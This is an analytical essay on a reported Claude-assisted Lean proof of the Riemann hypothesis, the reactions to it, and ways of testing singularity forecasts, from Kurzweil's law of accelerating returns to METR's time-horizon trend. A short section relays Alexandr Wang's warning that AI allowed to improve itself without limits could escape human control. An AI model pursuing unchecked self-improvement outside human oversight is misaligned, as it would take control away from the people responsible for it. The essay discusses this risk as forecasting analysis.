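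### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026 a mathematical result led one of the world's best-known businessmen to announce the singularity. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, states that a formula called the zeta function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2. These zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. Primes become rarer as numbers get larger, making up 25 per cent of the numbers up to 100 but only about 7.8 per cent of those up to a million. If the hypothesis is true, the standard estimate of how many primes lie below x is never wrong by much more than the square root of x.

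On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with an internal version of Claude, the company's AI model. Instead of a paper, he posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The code also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis for a larger family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

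A day later the volunteers and organisations that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, declared "full confidence" in the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things they had checked:

1. **The statement.** Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts in number theory had vetted.
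2. **The build.** Dozens of people had compiled the whole library without errors.
3. **The match.** Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. **The logic.** Several proof checkers, which different people had written in different programming languages, accepted every step.

The third check is needed because Lean can show that an argument proves the sentence at the top of a file, but it can't check whether that sentence states the famous problem. The fourth guards against bugs in Lean itself. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small program called the kernel does the checking, and that a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another that someone wrote separately.

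Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own check. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he reports that all 175,187 files compiled, that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, and that a separate kernel accepted all 1,484,729 declarations on which the theorems depend. He ran the check with Claude Code, an Anthropic product, but the results came from the kernels, not Claude. Anthropic went public that same week and had an obvious interest in good publicity, but that interest doesn't affect the kernels' results, and anyone can run the kernels.

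### What Alpöge contributed

None of these checks shows who had the ideas. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge adapted a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove an easier counterpart of the hypothesis. Stepanov's method relies on a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced that technique with a long chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. It proposed √X links for a sum over numbers up to X, or a thousand links for a sum up to a million.

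Root.cz's Czech report *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes a central idea of the proof as a conflict between divisibility and size. For example, a whole number divisible by 1,000 can't lie between 1 and 999. Alpöge and Claude construct objects that are both highly divisible and limited in size, and use this conflict to get the estimates they need.

Alpöge writes that he guided the work to the right setting and that Claude then "far outpaced" him. He admits he doesn't yet understand all of the mathematics. But Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that Claude was not working autonomously, and that Alpöge has not revealed his prompts or how much computing power he used. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes a news report in which Steven Strogatz of Cornell compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very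 fast horse.

An earlier attempt suggests that Alpöge's guidance mattered. In August, Anthropic reported that a research version of Claude had failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis when asked, though it had produced a new result on a related question. Three months later, Claude succeeded with Alpöge guiding it. Anthropic may have improved the model in between, so the guidance may not explain the whole difference.

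### What mathematicians and the Clay Institute say

Most experts accept that the proof is correct but disagree about its value. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, was 98 or 99 per cent certain even before the Lean communities had finished. He later called himself "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Brian Conrad of Stanford thought it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. The mathematician Eugenia Cheng, quoted in The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, compared the proof to reaching the top of Everest by helicopter, a feat of engineering but not of mountaineering.

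The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof. Its president, Martin Bridson, called the announcement historic, but in early December the institute had not decided whether Alpöge should get the money. Its rules predate modern AI, and it will not award the prize until it completes its own formal verification.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a much shorter version of the proof, about 76,000 lines long, and it passed Rubinstein's checks the next day. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge said on 23 November that the figure of 250,000 pages for the written proof had been a joke, but many reports still repeat it.

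People are still working to understand the argument. Rubinstein's 265-page guide reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright. On 2 December Olga Holtz of Berkeley published a six-page note which, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026), sets out the core of the argument in a form people can follow. No journal has published a complete account for human readers. As of 1 December, Root.cz had found no documented error of substance.

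### What the proof shows about the six claims

On 22 November Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, wrote, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity" (Mint, *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’ as Meta AI chief warns*). He was replying to a joke about the Riemann hypothesis, and El Cronista (2026) notes that he did not name a model or offer specific evidence. The day before, he had described the proof as the work of superintelligence, so it is reasonable to test his declaration against it.

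| Claim | What the proof adds |
|---|---|
| Human level | Strong evidence, in mathematics |
| Wide generality | Little |
| Self-improvement | Indirect evidence only |
| High speed | Some evidence, about progress in mathematics |
| One system in the lead | Nothing |
| Action without human direction | Nothing in favour, since Alpöge steered the work |

Even on the first claim, the evidence is weaker than Musk's "super intelligence" requires. On the same day as Alpöge's release, the mathematician Alessandro Masullo made public an incomplete draft of a different proof, about 900 pages long. He had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI. Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, found it credible and without major gaps. If the proof holds up, an unaided human can prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude's advantage would then be speed, since its work with Alpöge took about six weeks. A mind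 that is faster than a human's but of roughly the same quality is superhuman only in Vinge's weak sense.

Yudkowsky draws the more alarming conclusion about generality. He said people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* quotes him but raises another possibility, that the ability to prove such theorems may not extend far beyond mathematics and code. AI might then solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. A test is more convincing when it is named in advance, but chess was once such a test too, and Deep Blue passed it without being generally intelligent. Mathematics also suits machines especially well because Lean can check a proof completely, and there is no comparable program for tasks like planning a wedding.

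The evidence about speed comes mostly from missed forecasts. In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said that the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to a solution. Terence Tao, widely regarded as the leading living mathematician, had recently suggested that people and AI might prove it together by 2050. Superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting contests, gave only a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Prize problem, a group that includes the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of 2026. So AI has improved at mathematics much faster than many informed people expected. An intelligence explosion also requires AI's own work to make AI improve at an increasing rate.

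The announcements in mathematics look more like a close race than one system pulling ahead. OpenAI announced a solution to another Millennium Prize problem in September and released hundreds of mathematical results in October.

### LeCun's reply

Yann LeCun answered Musk the same day. "We have superintelligence but we still don't have level-5 autonomous driving", he wrote, referring to cars that can drive anywhere in any conditions without human help. According to NDTV (2026), he added that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, while companies have billions of hours of driving data, and that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training.

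His examples are evidence about generality and, because they compare learning speeds, about intelligence as Chollet defines it. They also count against Musk's claim that superintelligence had arrived "unequivocally". That word is wrong because machines are still worse than teenagers in at least one large field.

Readers replied that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, which is a fair point and weakens the comparison of 20 hours with billions. They also replied that driverless cars already carry paying passengers, which shows that machines can drive well in some places but is still less than level 5. A supporter of Musk could also say that driving is a physical skill and that superintelligence concerns only mental ability. Under a definition like Hendrycks's, which leaves out physical skill, the robots would be irrelevant. Driving is harder to exclude, because much of the difficulty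 lies in judging what other people are about to do.

LeCun's reply doesn't address the other claims. A system that couldn't park a car might still do AI research well enough to speed up its own development, since that work doesn't require a body. His examples refute the announcement that superintelligence is here, but they are poor evidence against the forecast that AI research will soon be automated.

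### Wang's warning

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, also wrote about the proof on 22 November. His post begins almost as boldly as Musk's, with "Superintelligence is arriving", but he gives an argument and attaches a condition to his main warning. Put together from TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* and ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), the argument is:

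1. The Riemann hypothesis may be the most intellectually demanding problem people have ever devised, and AI has helped to prove it.
2. AI research is much less intellectually demanding.
3. So lack of intelligence no longer keeps AI from doing AI research. The remaining gaps are specialist know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation.
4. So AI will probably soon automate that research and become clearly superhuman at it.
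5. *If* people then let it improve itself without limits, it is hard to imagine that they could stay in control.

As a precedent for the fourth step, Wang recalls that OpenAI's o3 model began to solve the hardest problems of a school mathematics competition in December 2024, when models still lacked practical skills. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) reports that Wang thinks progress on those skills over the following two years made models good at programming and cybersecurity.

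The second step is doubtful because it treats difficulty as a single scale. Choosing which experiment to run may take less brilliance than proving the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody can check the choice with Lean. Researchers test it by training a model, which takes time and expensive hardware. If experimentation is the main thing left, as Wang says, it could also keep the process slow. The first step leaves out Alpöge's guidance, and a proof that needed an expert guide is weaker evidence that AI can do research without one.

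Wang's warning covers self-improvement, speed and the loss of human direction. He doesn't claim that one system will dominate. Because the warning is conditional, the fact that today's machines can't drive doesn't refute it. He added the next day that "this path is not inevitable". In Chalmers's terms, he hopes people will supply a defeater by choosing not to allow unlimited self-improvement.

Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician quoted in Common Dreams, agreed with most of the post but pointed out that Wang did not offer to slow Meta down or ask the government to step in. That is a fair criticism of Wang's proposals, but it doesn't affect his reasoning about what would happen without limits.

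### Direction, speed and scale

*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) explains why sceptics and believers so often misunderstand each other. It attributes three claims to the believers: AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI, this will quickly lead to superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world shortly afterwards. Each claim combines a direction with a speed and a scale. For example, "AI will do more and more of the research that improves AI" is a direction, and adding "within three years, and so well that progress becomes ten times faster" gives it a speed and a scale.

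Williams leans towards scepticism, partly because claims about the largest and fastest change in history should need very strong evidence. But he thinks the best sceptical arguments show at most that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence patchier and social change more gradual than believers expect. In his view, none disproves even the fast version, and none is an argument against the direction of change. He cites a finding by the research organisation METR that is more direct evidence about self-improvement than any theorem: since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks at nearly twice their earlier rate, probably in large part because of AI's own contribution.

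The Riemann proof fits this pattern. It supports Musk and Wang's shared view that machines are moving towards doing intellectual work that only a few experts could once do. Musk was wrong to conclude from this trend that the singularity had already arrived.

But being right about direction is a modest achievement, because people who regard AI as an ordinary technology, comparable to electricity, also expect it to become more capable and do more research. They disagree with Wang about whether the change will take two years or forty, and whether research will go twice as fast or a thousand times as fast. Williams argues that sceptics should still take the fast version into account when societies decide what to do, because they can't rule it out. That seems right, since a government that waited for proof of the speed might get it too late to act.

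## How to check a forecast that extends a trend

Forecasters usually get a date for AGI or the singularity by extending a trend. They measure how fast a quantity has been growing, assume the growth will continue, and find the year when the quantity would reach a level they consider important. The date can be no more reliable than the measurements and the curve fitted to them, and it also depends on the level the forecaster chose.

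### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil made the best-known forecast of this kind. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he plotted the speed per $1,000, adjusted for inflation, of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. He used a logarithmic scale, on which equal steps up the page multiply the quantity by the same amount, so steady exponential growth makes a straight line. His data curved upwards because the doubling time shortened. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

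The machines use five technologies: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law covers only the last. Kurzweil's central claim is that each technology follows an S-shaped curve, with a slow start, a rapid rise and a levelling off. When one technology stalls, he argues, a new one takes over, and the S-curves join into one long exponential. He expected engineers to run out of ways to shrink transistors by 2019 and to carry on by building circuits in three dimensions.

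He attributes the growth to feedback. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that power is proportional to knowledge (V = a·W) and that computers add to knowledge in proportion to their power (dW/dt = b·V), so dW/dt = a·b·W, which is ordinary exponential growth. Because success also attracts money, he then lets spending N grow exponentially too, which changes the second equation to dW/dt = b·N·V. The growth *rate* now grows exponentially, producing a "double exponential". The simplified formula he prints for this case is mistaken, because its exponent grows only with the square of time, but his equations do lead to a double exponential, and so does the separate formula he fits to his data. The model leaves out the possibility that each new piece of knowledge is harder to produce than the last.

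The law's claim about computers is measurable and has independent support. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, estimates that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 per cent a year from 1940 to 2014. This 74-year average shows that the trend continued through several changes of technology, but it can't show that the fall was speeding up.

Kurzweil applies the law much more widely, to technology in general and to biological evolution before it. He estimates that the overall rate of progress doubles every ten years, and that the twenty-first century will therefore bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. A steady ten-year doubling would give about 14,800 years; his figure is higher because he assumes some further acceleration. Nobody has a unit for overall progress, so nobody can check these estimates. Even for computers,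 four changes of technology are little evidence for a law.

### How he gets to 2029 and 2045

The 2005 book turns the curve into dates in five steps:

1. A human brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations a second. The 2001 essay had used twice that: 100 billion neurons, with 1,000 connections each, at 200 calculations a second per connection.
2. By about 2020, $1,000 buys that much computing. The essay had said 2023.
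3. By the mid-2020s, brain scans give researchers a working model of human intelligence, and by 2029 a computer can pass for a human in conversation.
4. By the early 2030s, machines have more computing capacity than all living human brains together.
5. In 2045, the machine intelligence created in that one year is a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. Kurzweil calls this the singularity.

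Errors in the first step matter less than one might expect. If computing per dollar doubles every year, a brain estimate that is too low by a factor of 100 delays the second step by less than seven years. Kurzweil points out this strength of exponential forecasts.

The second step seems to have come late. In late 2022, Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card cost $1,599, or roughly $1,000 in 2001 dollars. It performs about 8 × 10¹³ calculations a second at ordinary precision, and perhaps ten times as many at the low precision that AI programs can use. The trend was real, but it ran below Kurzweil's projection, since even the higher figure is well short of 10¹⁶.

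The date of 2029 also depends on the third step, in which computing power becomes intelligence, and a price curve cannot establish that. The date of 2045 depends on an arbitrary threshold. If Kurzweil had defined the singularity as the point when machines match all human brains together, his own figures would put it in the early 2030s. He set the threshold a billion times higher. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him using the same number in a prediction that by 2045 people will multiply their effective intelligence "a billion fold" by merging with machines.

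*The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) kept both of Kurzweil's dates but changed the explanation of how the first would be met. In 2005 he expected the software to come mainly from copying the brain's methods. The 2024 book instead discusses chatbots and lists the gaps engineers would have to close by 2029. When a forecast keeps its date after its mechanism changes, it may be robust because several mechanisms could produce the same result, or the date may never have depended much on the mechanism.

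### Three curves that look alike at first

*Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes the singularity theory as basically a claim about how fast machine intelligence will grow. In mathematics, the word "singularity" fits only some kinds of growth.

**Exponential growth** is proportional to the quantity itself:

dx/dt = k·x, so x = x₀·e^(kt).

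With k = 0.1 a year, the quantity doubles every 6.9 years. After a century it is about 22,000 times its starting value, but it is still finite, because an exponential has a finite value at every date.

**Hyperbolic growth** is slightly more than proportional:

dx/dt = k·x^(1+ε), so x = x₀ ÷ (1 − ε·k·x₀^ε·t)^(1/ε).

The bracket shrinks to zero, and x becomes infinite, at t = 1/(ε·k·x₀^ε). With k = 0.1, ε = 0.5 and x₀ = 1, that is 1/(0.5 × 0.1), or 20 years. This time is finite because each doubling takes only about 71 per cent as long as the one before. The first takes 5.9 years, the second 4.1 and the third 2.9, and the endless series of doubling times adds up to 20 years.

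**Logistic growth** has a ceiling, M:

dx/dt = k·x·(1 − x/M).

While x is small, the last factor is close to 1, so the curve is almost exponential. As x approaches M, growth slows toward zero. All three curves in this table start at 1 with k = 0.1, and the logistic one has a ceiling of 100.

| Years | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 4 | 2.7 |
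| 19 | 6.7 | 400 | 6.3 |
| 20 | 7.4 | infinite | 6.9 |
| 40 | 55 | – | 36 |
| 60 | 403 | – | 80 |

After ten years the exponential and the logistic differ by less than 2 per cent, which ordinary measurement error would hide. The percentage growth rate distinguishes the curves better than the level. It stays constant in an exponential, rises with the quantity in a hyperbola, and falls steadily in a logistic, reaching half its original value when the quantity is at half its ceiling. An analyst therefore needs data that cover many doublings, measured in the same units throughout.

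A trend whose doubling times keep shortening does not necessarily reach infinity. In Kurzweil's double exponential, the doubling times shrink roughly in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. That series has no finite sum, so the curve gets extremely steep but never reaches infinity. Kurzweil accepts this. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006), he writes that discussions of infinity are "not relevant" and that he is comparing the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, which is hard to see past. His singularity is therefore a judgement about when growth becomes too fast for people to follow, and its date can't be calculated from an equation.

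A limit on growth barely affects the data while the trend is still far below it. Finding the limit requires knowing what constrains the process, such as the size of atoms or the supply of electricity.

### The objection that exponential growth ends

The physicist Paul Davies wrote in his *Nature* review of the 2005 book that the key point about exponential growth is that it never lasts. Someone who extrapolated progress in space travel from the 1969 Moon landing would have expected large lunar bases long before now.

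The historian Michael Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, thinks that Kurzweil's reasoning soon becomes absurd if taken literally. Bess takes it to mean that progress doubles in 14 years, doubles again in seven, and so on. If each period were half as long as the last, growth would be hyperbolic and become infinite after 28 years. But Kurzweil's basic premise is that the rate of progress doubles every decade, and a rate that does so never becomes infinite. Bess's objection is stronger as a practical point, that real processes run out of something they need to continue.

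In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), the physicist Theodore Modis argues that apparent exponentials in nature are the early stages of S-curves. He calculates that when an S-curve has reached 13 per cent of its ceiling, the matching exponential is 15 per cent higher, a gap he thinks most readers would call significant. Kurzweil often refers to the "knee" of the curve, where growth starts to transform society. Modis places that knee at 7 to 13 per cent of the ceiling for American oil production, transistors on Intel's microprocessors, and world population. If he is right, a trend at its knee can grow at most another 14-fold, which is far too little for a singularity.

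In a reply that the publisher printed with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil says that his own book makes the same point about S-curves and that he never claimed every exponential continues. He says his law covers the price and capacity of information technology, so Modis's discussions of car accidents, AIDS cases and GDP are irrelevant to it. He also rejects the number of Internet users as a measure, because "the number of people doing anything is going to saturate". He says the right measure is calculations per second per dollar. It had kept growing for more than a century, and he estimated that physics still allowed it to improve by a factor of trillions.

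Modis answers the idea of one S-curve after another by pointing out that a chain of small S-curves can form part of a large one, which also levels off. Italy built its railways in three waves, for example, and the process still ended. A record of past handovers from one curve to the next doesn't guarantee another, so Kurzweil is wrong to call this point irrelevant. He concedes that the long exponential has a limit, so the two men disagree about how far away it is.

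Modis's forecasts have done badly on that question. He expected the number of transistors on a chip to grow less than eightfold. Intel's 2012 Poulson processor had about 3 billion, which implies a ceiling of about 25 billion, but Nvidia's 2022 H100 has 80 billion. The H100 is a graphics processor, whereas Modis counted Intel's microprocessors, but developers train AI on chips like it. He also expected Internet use to stay close to 67 per cent of people in the European Union and to level off temporarily at 33 per cent outside Europe and the United States. About nine in ten Europeans and roughly three-quarters of people worldwide are now online.

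His own population figures show the difficulty. An S-curve that he fits to world population from 1900 to 2009 is already flattening, while one that he fits to the years 0 to 2000 rises to a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people in the year 2700. Nearly all the difference comes from the starting date. Modis gives an uncertainty of up to 75 per cent for the larger ceiling, far too little to cover the gap between the two. Predicting a ceiling from a trend's early years is about as speculative as predicting that there isn't one.

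### Kurzweil's milestones

Kurzweil supports the wider law with a chart of major events, from the origin of life to the Internet, that get closer together in time toward the present. One of the chart's main sources is a data set that Modis compiled, and Modis thinks the data can't support the law.

Modis collected 15 timelines of turning points in the history of the universe and grouped their 302 events into 28 milestones. Only 12 of the timelines were independent. One reached him without dates, so he added them himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. One item came from an assignment that a biology professor posted online for his class. In *The Singularity Myth* (2005), Modis accuses Kurzweil of failing to verify data and estimate uncertainties, and admits that his own data have the same faults.

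To turn the list into a forecast, Modis defines a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next milestone. If all milestones are equally important, halving that time doubles the change. He then fits two curves to the change per milestone.

| Next milestones | Exponential fit | Logistic fit |
|---|---|---|
| 29th | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30th | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31st | 2018 | 2146 |
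| 32nd | 2020 | 2270 |

The exponential fit produces a milestone every six days by 2022, and the rate becomes infinite less than a year later. This is possible because the fit is exponential in the number of milestones, not in years. Each gap between milestones is a bit less than half the previous one, so the growth is hyperbolic in calendar time.

Infinite change did not arrive in 2022 or 2023. Two decades after his first study, Modis also noted in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that none of the milestones due by 2018 had appeared, and he took this as support for the logistic curve. The forecast of infinite change clearly failed, but the milestone forecast is harder to judge because someone has to decide what counts as a milestone. A historian could easily argue that the deep learning of the 2010s was one. Kurzweil had rejected this kind of extrapolation years earlier.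 In 2006 he told the writer Kevin Kelly that a straight line can be extended only if the time axis is linear and technologies exist to sustain the growth. His milestone chart has a logarithmic time axis that counts backwards from the present. On such an axis, events seem to accelerate towards the present whatever year the chart is made.

A more serious problem, as Modis points out, is that people know far more about recent events and rate them more highly, so a list of great events will bunch towards the present even if change never accelerated. He mentions someone who told him to add Facebook to the list because it was as important as the Internet. The milestones therefore give little support to either curve, and the evidence for Kurzweil's law has to come from things people can measure, such as the price of computing.

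### Nordhaus's economic tests

Cheap computing alone won't necessarily transform an economy. Nordhaus notes that consumers may love their iPhones, but they can't eat the electronic output. He asks what conditions would make the whole economy grow faster and faster as computers improve, then looks for those conditions in American data.

His model has two inputs, labour and information capital, such as computers and software. The result depends on how easily one can replace the other, which economists measure by the *elasticity of substitution*. If it is below 1, labour becomes the bottleneck and improvements in computing eventually stop mattering. If it is above 1, firms keep shifting towards information capital until it in effect produces output by itself. That output pays for more information capital, whose quality keeps improving, and the economy's growth rate rises without limit.

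In one simulation Nordhaus keeps the supply of labour constant, lets technology improve capital by 10 per cent a year, and sets the elasticity at 1.25. Growth looks unremarkable for decades, then goes off his chart after about 70 years. Wages also grow explosively, though labour's share of income shrinks towards nothing. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* notes how odd it is that growth accelerates although the rate of innovation never changes. Strictly, this is Kurzweil's kind of curve, in which the growth rate rises exponentially but stays finite at every date. Nordhaus therefore dates the singularity to when the economy's growth reaches 20 per cent a year, a rate that doubles it in less than four years.

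He applies six tests:

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What the data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily (elasticity above 1) | Close to 1, and hard to distinguish from it | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth is rising | It peaked in the 1950s and was about 1% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Capital takes a rising share of income | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
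| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | The ratio had been falling slowly | Negative |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Rising, mainly because of software and other intellectual property | Positive |
| Official figures hide fast productivity growth | No broad surge in industries outside information technology | Negative |

For the two positive tests, he asks how long the trend would take to reach the level associated with a singularity. In his simulation, growth passes 20 per cent a year when capital takes about 80 per cent of income. At the pace since 2000, capital would reach that share around 2100, give or take 20 years. The share of information capital would take more than a century to reach the level for its test. He also checks whether consumers are shifting their spending towards the goods whose prices fall fastest. Across 89 categories since 1929,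 they have moved slightly the other way, which slows growth by about 0.1 per cent a year.

Overcoming Bias counts four of the six predictions as rejected, which is a little harsh, since Nordhaus calls one of the four ambiguous. The main limitation is that the tests are old. The journal version appeared in 2021, and the data in the 2017 draft end in 2014 or 2015, years before ChatGPT. The tests show that no economic singularity was under way then, but they can't exclude one that started later.

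The dates are also less certain than the test results. Nordhaus gets 2100 by extending a straight line, but the model he is testing predicts a curve that bends upwards. If the model were right, a straight line fitted to the decades before the upturn would give a date that is too late. His tests are more useful when repeated every few years. An economy heading for his kind of singularity should show rising productivity growth and a rapidly rising capital share, and both can be checked in published statistics.

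### METR's time horizon

The trend people now cite most often comes from METR. Its researchers give AI models software tasks and measure each task's difficulty by how long a human expert would need. A model's 50 per cent *time horizon* is the length of task it completes about half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, gives the horizon's doubling time as 196 days over the whole series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

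In February 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. A working month of 167 hours is 13.9 times as long, or 3.8 doublings, so if the trend continues, the horizon will reach a month in 3.8 times the doubling time. But Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The table shows how uncertainty about the starting horizon and the doubling time affects the date.

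| Doubling time | Starting from 5.3 hours | From 12 hours | From 66 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | April 2027 | January 2027 | June 2026 |
| 131 days | November 2027 | June 2027 | July 2026 |
| 196 days | October 2028 | February 2028 | October 2026 |

If the trend stood at 12 hours in February, the choice of doubling time moves the forecast date by 13 months. Uncertainty about that starting point moves the date by 16 months, assuming a doubling time of 131 days. The starting point matters at least as much as the slope, though people argue about it much less.

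The interval is wide because the models now pass nearly all the tasks, so the few remaining failures are weak evidence of how much further they could go. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite has few very long tasks, and that the human time for many of those is estimated, not measured. In May METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer. So when the dates in the last column passed, METR couldn't check whether they were right. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported on 20 November that the abilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

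Forecasts of this trend have been both too high and too low. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025, but acknowledged in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that progress had been slower. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. Within weeks Opus 4.6 was at 12 hours, and by early March she considered her forecasts much too conservative.

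A forecast that extends a trend depends on whether the growth is exponential or faster. Greenblatt gave doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Doubling times would shorten like this if growth were hyperbolic or double exponential, or if it had switched once from a slower exponential to a faster one when developers began training models to reason. A single switch would fit Kurzweil's picture of a new technology starting its own S-curve, which may level off as earlier ones did. METR's series has too few doublings since that training began to distinguish these possibilities.

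Even a hyperbolic trend in time horizon would not necessarily indicate an intelligence explosion, because the time horizon can become infinite without one. A system that was as likely to finish a year-long project as a one-hour task would have no finite time horizon. It would be extremely useful, but its intelligence would not be infinite.

METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved nearly twice as fast since October 2025 also suggests acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier rate, and METR attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in development. METR adds that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the contrast, and that Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence METR found most useful. Two growth rates,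 one before October 2025 and one after, aren't enough to establish the shape of a growth curve. If the rate rises again as the models improve, the case for faster-than-exponential growth will be much stronger.

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the horizon greatly overstates what AI can do in practice. Benchmark tasks have to be ones that a program can mark as passed or failed, and such tasks are tidier than most work. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google in which models manage far shorter jobs than forecasts based on METR's chart predict. The horizon for real work at OpenAI, measured at an 80 per cent success rate, also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than those forecasts implied.

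Naam's evidence is the best available reason not to read "a working month" as "a month of an employee's work". But it is imperfect, because staff who get a better model tend to give it harder and vaguer jobs, so success rates can stay flat even as models improve. A fair comparison would give this year's and last year's models the same sample of real jobs, with people timing and judging the results. That would be slow and expensive, but it would measure what the forecasts are about.

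## How to check the step from faster computers to human-level AI

A forecaster can use the price of computing to work out how much arithmetic a dollar will buy, but not how anyone will turn that arithmetic into a mind. Kurzweil conceded in his 1999 book, as quoted in The New York Review of Books, that brute computation is not enough and that machines would also need unifying formulas. Gordon Moore, after whom Moore's law is named, was more doubtful. He argued in 2008 that a singularity was unlikely ever to occur because the human brain is so complex, according to Stanford University's *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth*.

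A forecast based on hardware therefore needs an explanation of how computing power would lead to intelligence. Researchers could copy a working brain, develop a theory of intelligence and engineer a mind from it, or train a fairly simple learning program with more and more data and computing power. Early arguments about Kurzweil's forecasts were mostly about copying and engineering, but today's most capable systems came from training.

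### Kurzweil's route through the brain

Kurzweil defended his timetable for human-level AI in July 2006, in a talk to fellows of AAAI, a leading AI society, according to notes by Chao and Aggarwal (2006), in *AAAI Fellows' Symposium*. Proulx (2007), in a summary of Goertzel's paper on Kurzweil, describes a route with four steps:

1. Scan human brains in great detail.
2. Build emulations, which are programs that behave as the scanned brains do.
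3. Study the emulations to find out how intelligence works.
4. Use that knowledge to build AI systems that can improve themselves.

Kurzweil was more interested in the brain's principles than in copying it perfectly. The neuroscientist Christof Koch placed people who simulate the brain on a spectrum, from "biological chauvinists", who want to account for every ion channel and neuron, to mathematicians who want to replicate the mind purely as an algorithm. *Brain Building?* (McCray, 2013) puts Kurzweil at the algorithmic end. His plan would work only if most of the brain's biological detail doesn't matter to its intelligence.

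His main reason for thinking so was the size of the human genome. It has about 3 billion letters, which at two bits each come to roughly 800 million bytes. Much of the sequence is repetitive, so he estimated that lossless compression would shrink it to about 50 million bytes, as Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) quotes him. He thought that describing the full state of one adult brain would take thousands of trillions of bytes. He reasoned that the genome contains the brain's design, so the design must be far simpler than the finished brain, and simple enough for engineers to handle.

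The biologist PZ Myers objected to this argument in 2010 because a brain grows through long chains of interactions among cells, which the DNA sequence doesn't describe. Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to read the brain's design off the genome, and Skepticblog notes that the two men agreed it couldn't be done. They still disagreed about whether a small genome means a simple brain. In *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010), Myers added that Kurzweil had given no reason for his two-decade timescale except a vague appeal to exponential growth.

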